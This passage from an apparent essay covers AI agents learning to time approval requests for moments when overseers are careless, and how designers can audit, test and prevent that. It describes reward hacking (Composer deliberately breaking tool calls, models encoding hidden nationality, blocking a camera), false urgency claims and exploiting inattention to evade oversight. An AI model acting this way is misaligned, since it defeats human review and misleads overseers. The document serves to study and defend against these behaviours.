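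Other features do not carry over to timing. The model could change its words immediately, while an agent that times its requests has to pass up a chance of approval now for a better chance later. Williams and colleagues trained on only one or two steps, and found that training over longer periods was too unstable to increase the harm much. The notes also described lasting traits in plain words, whereas a person's attention changes within minutes and leaves only indirect signs. No real people took part, so the results do not show how often users would reward such behavior.

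### What systems have learned about when to ask

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an agent learning to send approval requests when people are careless, but several systems have learned parts of that behavior for other purposes.

*Pulse* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to interrupt its user during a long task. Before training, the agent interrupted 494 times. After training with no penalty in the reward for wrong interruptions, the total rose to 557 and the success rate of interruptions fell from 75.1 to 68.4 percent. With a one-point penalty, the total fell to 346. *ProActor* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, with language models as judges, to time offers of help. Changing one weight in its reward made the agent act sooner.

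Composer, a deployed coding agent, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues report that its editing rate would have dropped sharply if they had not noticed the problem and changed the reward. Composer was avoiding bad ratings rather than seeking careless approvals, and a clarifying question does not ask for permission. But the case shows that a small gap in a reward can change when a deployed agent asks questions.

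### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A designer can start by separating the scheduler from the agent, so that the agent submits a request and other software decides when to show it. The model by Wang and colleagues has this structure for clarifying questions, with a central controller that decides which questions to submit and which one the person answers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in OpenAI's Codex that separates approval from the work instead, with a second agent that approves or denies the first agent's actions when they cross the sandbox boundary.

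The scheduler should also not see the content of requests, so that it cannot learn to save bad ones for hurried moments. Even then, a scheduler rewarded for approvals would still have an incentive to send requests when people are hurried. In the example above, it would earn 54 more points by sending every request at hurried moments.

A scheduler with no information about the requests could not save risky ones for times when the person is likely to review them carefully. As a compromise, it could receive only a rough risk rating, like the one in the previous section, assigned by fixed rules that the agent can't control. Those rules would have to rate related steps together.

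Removing approval from the scheduler's reward is more important than blindness. The designer can reward low interruption costs and short delays instead, but other measures can still reward approval indirectly. If a careful answer takes 40 seconds and a careless one takes five, a reward for fast answers favors asking when the person is careless. User ratings may have the same effect, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Choosing between versions of a scheduler is also a form of training, so a company that keeps the version with the fewest complaints may select for careless approvals even if the reward doesn't include them.

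It is harder to remove approval from the agent's own reward, because the agent often needs permission to finish a task. If developers left refused tasks out of the training data, the agent could learn to provoke refusals on difficult tasks. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded training examples in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Giving full credit for a refusal would also encourage the agent to provoke refusals, since an agent with a 60 percent chance of finishing a task would receive more reward, on average, if the person refused.

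Later audits are a better basis for the scheduler's reward than approval. An independent reviewer checks a sample of approved actions and penalizes the scheduler for each one the person should have refused. In the example, sending requests at hurried moments gains the scheduler 54 points but lets 35 more bad actions through. If auditors check one approval in ten and recognize every bad action, they will find 3.5 of the 35 on average, so the penalty for each must exceed 54 / 3.5, or about 15 points, to remove the incentive to choose hurried moments. If auditors recognize only half of the bad actions they check, the penalty must exceed about 31 points.

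GitHub made a comparable change to Copilot, its code-suggestion tool. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It added a measure of how much accepted text stayed in the code. Software can count the characters that remain, but approvals are harder to check because an auditor has to judge, possibly weeks later, whether a person should have refused an action. Auditors can also get tired, and they may depend on the agent's account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such accounts with the raw logs.

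Designers can also withhold data about the person's attention from the agent, including their calendar, keystrokes and response times. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that paid annotators are harder for a model to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual annotator. But an agent can read the clock, and one that manages email or meetings needs the calendar for its work. It can also learn from how long the person takes to answer a request. Software could hide most of this information by releasing answers to the agent only every five minutes, but that would add an average delay of two and a half minutes.

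Adding a random delay to requests makes it harder for an agent to choose exactly when a person sees them. If the person is careless for five minutes and the agent sends a request at the start, a delay drawn uniformly from zero to 20 minutes gives the request only a one in four chance of arriving within those five minutes. If each minute of delay costs 1 cent, the average cost is 10 cents per request. The delay doesn't help if the person is careless all Friday afternoon, and it can also move a request away from a time when the person would have read it closely.

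Urgent requests have to skip both the queue and the random delay, which gives the agent a reason to exaggerate urgency. Suppose skipping the queue is worth one point to the agent. If auditors check one urgency claim in five and deduct five points for each false one they find, a false claim gains the agent nothing on average. A ten-point penalty would deter false claims more strongly, but it would also discourage some useful warnings. The agent would then gain only from claims that were more likely to be true than false, so it would not report a 40 percent chance that the company's website was about to fail.

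Even with these safeguards, the agent can influence when it asks for approval by choosing the order of its steps. It can do a risky step first, at nine in the morning, or leave it until last, at five. Requiring the agent to list its foreseeable requests when the task begins would limit this, because the scheduler could show them to the person before the agent needs the answers. But some requests only become foreseeable halfway through, and there are often good reasons to leave a deletion until last. Testers can look for suspicious patterns across requests, but a single late request is weak evidence that the agent timed it to win approval.

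Separate software also cannot change the person's own incentives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent not benefit from the output they approve. A developer who wants the task finished by five benefits from the output and may prefer not to read the request.

### Removing the reward for waiting

An agent that delays a request until the person is hurried is following a plan with two steps, waiting and then asking. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the waiting step credit for the approval that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that withholds this credit. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

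r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

in situation s. Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's rating of how useful the action seems for the future. This "approval" is a score given during training, not permission to act. The agent can still learn plans of many steps, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later situations and rewards. They also compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small test environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests, which the model's poor programs could pass. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it had not written. In the second, a model summarized loan applications without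 mentioning nationality and then decided on them. Ordinary training led it to hide the nationality in the wording, and MONA did not. In the third, an agent moving boxes on a grid learned to block a camera under ordinary training but not under MONA.

Suppose an agent earns one point if a person approves a deletion, and the chance of approval is 20 percent now but 90 percent later, when the person is in a hurry. Under ordinary training, waiting is worth up to 0.9 points. Under MONA, waiting earns only the overseer's rating, which should be low if the agent has no good reason to wait.

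MONA does not stop an agent from exploiting a moment when the person is already careless. Suppose archiving the branches, which is safer than deleting them, earns 0.6 points. Asking to delete them earns an average of 0.2 when the person is reading and 0.9 when the person is hurried. An agent with information about the person's state does best to archive when the person is reading and ask when the person is hurried, and it can do this without planning ahead. If half of all moments are hurried and the agent cannot tell which, asking earns an average of 0.55, so it does best to archive every time. MONA and withholding attention data therefore address different parts of the problem.

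MONA also conflicts with rewards from later audits. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the agent for the result a fixed copy of the model achieved when it finished the task, instead of for the overseer's rating. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality, this time through the tone of its summaries. An audit that rewards the agent for outcomes could similarly bring back the incentive to wait. Auditors can reduce this risk by judging the agent's request on what was known when it asked, and by using outcomes to assess the scheduler.

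If developers treat an hour of work as one step, MONA doesn't stop the agent from timing its request within that hour. The method may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, when they thought developers could still find and fix most such problems, but agents have become far more capable since then.

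### A guarantee that depends on shared goals

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) examines when an agent can safely decide for itself whether to ask a person before acting. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The person can correct the action only if the agent asks and they oversee. If the agent asks and the person trusts, the action runs unchanged, much like when someone approves a request without reading it.

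The main theorem says that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the person worse off. It needs two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that the long-run value to each side has a shared part, Φ, and a part that its own choices do not affect:

V_agent = Φ + U_agent(person's policy)

V_person = Φ + U_person(agent's policy)

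If the agent gains by acting alone while the person's policy stays the same, the gain must come from Φ, and the person receives the same gain through Φ. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_person does not fall when the agent stops asking. The person's total therefore cannot fall.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the theorem almost obvious, because anything that benefits one side benefits the other equally. For this case they also prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce the oversight further on its own without losing safety.

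A test of the shared reward used 144 simulated tasks with tools such as email and payment services. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned to play the agent and the person overseeing it. On the 30 tasks held back for testing, the agent asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. Unlike a person, the model playing the overseer does not get tired, and in these tasks overseeing a risky step always prevented the harm.

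An agent that earns points for approvals does not meet the conditions. In the earlier example, a bad approval gives the scheduler one point and costs the person $20. Overman and Bayati prove a weaker result for nearly identical rewards. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ, the person can lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on future rewards. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40 points, while the penalty for a safety violation in one of their experiments was 50 points. The guarantee is therefore weak over a long task even when the goals differ only slightly.

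The theorem also compares asking only with not asking, so it doesn't cover when to ask. A designer could include the person's attention in the description of each situation, so that oversight works better at some times than at others. If the agent and the person truly shared a reward, the agent would then gain from asking when the person reviews well, because a missed mistake would lower its reward too. But the designer would first need good estimates of the person's catch rate at different times.

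### When favorable timing is legitimate

If a manager is running to a meeting, a considerate human assistant waits to ask for a signature until the manager can sit down and read the contract. The manager may also be more likely to sign then, so a higher chance of approval is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

Whether a rise in approvals is a problem depends on which requests are being approved. Suppose that, at a calmer moment, the person in the example approved 940 of the 950 harmless requests and only five of the 50 bad ones. Total approvals would rise from 922 to 945, even though the person caught more bad requests. A hurried manager can also refuse a harmless contract for lack of time to understand it, and better timing would prevent that mistake.

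A designer can judge a timing rule by asking whether the agent would make its request at the same moment if a justified refusal counted as much as a justified approval. A rule passes this test if the agent waits for the manager's phone call to end, but fails if the agent waits until the manager is about to leave for the airport because managers sign anything then.

An agent offering help can reasonably predict whether the person will say yes, because a refusal usually means that they don't want the help. Even for these offers, *PRISM* (2026) separates the chance that a user needs help from the chance that they will accept it. An approval request is also meant to let the person stop the agent, so a scheduler should not choose a moment to ask because it predicts the person will say yes.

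An employee may reasonably ask for a raise when the manager is in a good mood, because the manager knows the employee wants a yes and can allow for that. An agent's users are less likely to suspect that someone has timed a request to win their approval. Showing users the timing rule and letting them change it would make this fairer. They could then knowingly choose to receive low-risk requests when they will only glance at them.

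## Testing a scheduler before and after it is used

A designer needs only recorded days to test how well a scheduler predicts interruptibility. But each request in the log appeared at only one moment, so the log can't show whether people review more carefully at the moments the scheduler picks. To find that out, the designer has to vary the timing of requests while people use the scheduler, and plant test requests among the real ones.

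### Tests on recorded days

The designer should first set aside whole days for testing, preferably the latest ones, because a random split probably inflated the Interruption Workbench's accuracy. For example, the model could train on each user's first four weeks and predict the next two. In a second test, the designer leaves out one person at a time and trains the model on everyone else, to estimate how well the scheduler will work for a new user.

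Data sampled every minute over two working weeks contain 4,800 cases but cover only ten days. Minutes from the same day resemble each other, so a margin of error based on 4,800 independent cases would be far too small. A more realistic method is to draw ten days at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recalculate the accuracy, and do this many times to see how much the accuracy varies.

The designer should report the base rate for each person, because a pooled rate can make the model look better than it is. Suppose one user is busy 90 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the test includes the same number of cases from each. Always guessing "busy" is right 55 percent of the time, so a model with 80 percent accuracy looks good. But always guessing "busy" for the first user and "free" for the second is right 85 percent of the time, which is more accurate than the model.

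To check calibration, the designer groups the test cases by predicted probability and counts how often the person was busy in each group. If the model predicted about a 70 percent chance that the person was busy at each of 200 moments, and the person was busy in 90 of them, the observed rate was only 45 percent.

The last offline step is to compare the scheduler with rules that need no model. The table uses invented results for 100 requests and assumes that each interruption of a busy person costs $1.

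| Rule | Shown while busy | Average wait | Total cost if delay costs 1 cent a minute | Total cost at 5 cents a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show immediately | 50 | 0 minutes | $50 | $50 |
| Not during meetings | 35 | 6 minutes | $41 | $65 |
| Fixed hourly slot | 45 | 30 minutes | $75 | $195 |
| Model | 15 | 12 minutes | $27 | $75 |

The model is the cheapest option when delay costs 1 cent a minute, but at 5 cents it costs more than showing every request immediately. A good scheduler would wait less when delay costs more, so the designer should rerun the model for each delay cost. If the model then saves only a few cents per request compared with the rule "not during meetings", the rule may be the better choice, since users can understand it and it needs no record of their typing.

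### Random delivery times

Once people are using the scheduler, the software can randomly assign each new request to one of two groups. The scheduler chooses when to show requests in the first group. Requests in the second group appear at a random time within the allowed delay, so with a 30-minute limit, a request is equally likely to appear at any point in the next 30 minutes. The experiment excludes emergencies and requests to someone already watching the agent, because neither should be delayed.

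Without random assignment, a low catch rate at 5 p.m. might only reflect the kind of request agents make late in the day. The software should also balance the two groups within each risk level. If a user opens the queue early, the request stays in its original group. People probably open the queue when they are free, so moving those requests would bias the comparison.

The designer then compares the groups on four measures.

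| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Disruption | Time until the user resumes the earlier task, plus an occasional rating |
| Waiting time | Time the scheduler held the request, and separately the time the user took to answer |
| Approval rate | Share of real requests that users approve |
| Catch rate | Share of planted test requests that users refuse |

Combining these measures into one score would let a small gain in convenience hide a fall in the catch rate. The designer should report the waiting time for the slowest tenth of requests as well as the average, since a few very long waits can matter more to users than many short ones.

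Besides the catch rate, testers need to measure the share of harmless requests that people refuse. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searching baggage images found fewer threats when threats were rare, but also raised fewer false alarms. Conversely, a user who refuses anything unusual will catch every planted request but also block a good deal of useful work. An auditor can estimate how often users block useful work by checking a sample of refusals.

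### What the approval rate can hide

The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − q)

Suppose one request in a thousand is bad and the user refuses 3 percent of the harmless ones. The approval rate is 96.9 percent if they catch every bad request and 97.0 percent if they catch none. To detect that difference reliably between two groups, a designer would need about 460,000 requests in each.

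Now suppose better timing gives the user time to understand harmless requests they would otherwise have refused, and f falls from 3 to 2 percent. The approval rate rises by one percentage point, ten times as much as it would if the catch rate fell to zero. The same rise could occur because the user has stopped reading. Harmless requests are so much more common that the approval rate mostly measures how people respond to them, so the designer has to measure the catch rate directly.

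### Making test requests harmless and realistic

Other fields have used planted tests for years. At American airports, software inserts fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues cite both examples in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) and propose similar tests for the staff who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies. They report that nobody has yet published such a test.

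Anthropic made its test harmless by changing only the text of a prompt. This is harder to do in real work, because a user who approved the false text would also have answered a real request without seeing it. The software should instead add a separate request that no agent made. Clicking "approve" on it should do nothing, and the answer should not reach the agent or change the user's standing rules. Otherwise, a careless click on "always allow" could create a real permission. Some users will copy the command and run it themselves, so running it should also be harmless. For example, a request to delete a shared branch could name a decoy branch that exists only for the test.

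*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses, which would make tests resemble agents' real mistakes. Before a request is replayed, several people should independently agree that a careful user would refuse it. In Turan's simulation, the pragmatic persona labeled 87 of 125 actions safe and the cautious persona labeled 45 safe, so approving a disputed request may reflect a different view of the risk rather than carelessness.

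The choice of test can affect the result more than timing does. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organization over eight months. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked the link in a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked the link in one about vacation policy. Training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. If the group using a scheduler received easier tests than the comparison group, the scheduler's timing would look better than it was. Both groups should therefore receive the same tests equally often, and the designer should report results for obvious and subtle tests separately.

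### How often to test

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes the same effect in mammography, where clinicians missed cancers at 1 percent prevalence that they found at 50 percent.

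Frequent tests could therefore raise the catch rate they are supposed to measure. For a user who sees a bad request about every ten weeks, as in the earlier example, one test a week makes such requests eleven times as common. Testing more often would finish the experiment sooner but distort the catch rate more, so one test a week, at a random time, seems a sensible upper limit.

Telling people about a test also changes how they behave. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. They concluded that the training helped by reminding people of the threat, and that its content added little. A user who has just learned that a request they approved was a test will probably read the next few requests more closely. Keeping the test secret is worse, though, because a user who refuses a fake request to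 delete a shared branch may stop the agent and alert colleagues. The software should reveal each test once the user has answered, and the designer should report each user's first test separately, since no earlier test has influenced it.

A company could also keep the tests permanently, as airports do, to help people stay alert. The measured catch rate would then reflect normal working conditions. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening, so a second reviewer may be a better safeguard for the most serious requests.

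### Consent and the use of results

Users should agree to the tests beforehand and know roughly how often to expect them, but not when. Employees in the study by Ho and colleagues knew their employer ran phishing simulations, and the employer assured them that their results would not affect their employment.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to check whether reviewers are attentive, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or a change of task. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to evaluate performance. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score on projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. A developer facing similar consequences might refuse anything odd to protect their score, and the catch rate would no longer reflect ordinary review. It is safer to show individual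 results only to the user and pooled results to everyone else.

Giving people a lesson after each missed test may not help. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees, reported in *Phishing in Organizations*, and found that such training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible.

### When people learn to spot the tests

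Planted tests can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 images with projected threats from their own airport. By their ratings, 34 percent of such images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those projected onto bags.

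Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of projected threats. Even if they caught every unrealistic one, they must have caught about 82 percent of the others, so recognition cannot have raised the overall figure by much. Recognition distorts the measured rate far more when the true catch rate is low. Suppose users recognize 34 percent of test requests and refuse them all, but catch only 17 percent of the rest. The measured catch rate would be 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.17, or 45 percent.

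One way to detect this is to plant some harmless requests made by the same software. If users refuse those more often than real harmless requests, they are reacting to something that distinguishes the planted ones. A catch rate that rises from each user's first test to their fifth is another clue, though the tests may have made users more careful.

Colleagues can also warn each other. The phishing study *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reduced this risk by sending emails at random times each month. It never sent anyone the same template twice or more than ten emails in a year.

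### How many test requests are needed

To compare two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of planted requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 percent. The constant 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (80 percent power).

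For a fall from 17 to 5 percent, like the one among Anthropic's testers, n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144, or about 103. A fall from 17 to 13 percent is one-third as large but takes about twelve times as many tests to detect. The table assumes one test per user per week.

| Fall in catch rate | Tests per group | Time with one user | Time with 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 103 | 4 years | 4 weeks |
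| 17% to 13% | about 1,250 | 48 years | 50 weeks |

A single user's results would therefore come far too late to be useful, so the designer has to pool results across users. Even then, a small experiment can miss an important fall in the catch rate. If a request has an expected loss of $10 when nobody catches the mistake, a fall of four percentage points costs 40 cents, which could cancel everything the scheduler saves by avoiding interruptions. If both groups of 103 had a catch rate of 17 percent, the true difference could still be about ten points in either direction. The designer should report that range and not conclude that timing had no effect.

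Pooling also creates a problem, because some people are consistently more careful than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. People clicked 20 percent of the time if they had clicked in the previous campaign, compared with 9 percent if they had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people.

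If the designer put whole users in one group or the other, a few careless people could distort the result. The phishing figures imply a correlation of about 0.11 between one person's successive answers. With four tests per user, each group would then need 103 × (1 + 3 × 0.11), or about 137 tests. Assigning each request to a group at random avoids most of this problem because every user contributes to both groups.

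Hydari and colleagues also found that people were more likely to click again when successive emails used similar persuasion cues, which is another reason to vary the tests. A pooled average can hide a few users who have nearly stopped reviewing requests carefully, though one test a week provides too little data to identify them with any confidence.

### Signs that timing is chosen for approval

The same data can show whether a scheduler or an agent has begun to favor moments when people say yes. One sign is that users approve more requests but catch fewer planted ones. This could also happen if the agent has improved, because users would rightly approve more of its requests and might miss more planted ones after coming to expect harmless requests. In that case, the catch rate should fall about equally in both delivery groups. If it falls to 8 percent at the scheduler's chosen moments but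 stays at 16 percent at random ones, the timing caused the drop. A scheduler trained only to reduce disruption could pick the same moments by accident, so the designer should also train a copy without approval data and check whether its choices differ.

Requests of one kind may also cluster at particular hours. An agent that makes most of its deletion requests at 5 p.m. may be leaving cleanup until the end of a task. To test this, the designer can randomly assign similar four-hour tasks to start at 9 a.m. or 1 p.m. If the deletion requests arrive at about 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., the order of the work explains their timing. If nearly all arrive at 5 p.m., including those from tasks that started in the morning, the agent is probably responding to the time of day.

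A third sign is that the agent submits requests at different times once it has access to attention data, such as the user's calendar or response times. The agent may only be avoiding meetings, as a considerate colleague would. To check, the designer can provide the data in a random half of sessions and compare how the timing changes for harmless and risky requests. If the agent is being considerate, the timing of both kinds should shift, and the catch rate should hold steady or improve at the new times. If only risky requests shift, and they shift to times when the catch rate is lower, the agent is probably exploiting inattention.

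A designer who is unsure what determines the timing of an agent's requests can give it a calendar from a different week in a few sessions. If the requests follow the false calendar, the calendar, rather than the work, is determining their timing. These comparisons should be made during ordinary use, because human reviewers and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

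An agent's explanations may change along with the timing of its requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether the explanations become more confident or easier to skim as the user tires. Before the experiment starts, the designer should decide which results would be bad enough to justify replacing the scheduler with a simple rule.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it. An ordinary coding agent will usually not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants may.

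Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. A scheduler may hold back approval requests, but it should never delay access to the stop button. The system must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

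Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention planted tests or the timing of requests. But a provider whose reviewers approve most planted dangerous actions would find it hard to argue that those reviewers oversee the system effectively.

Under the 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, these duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.
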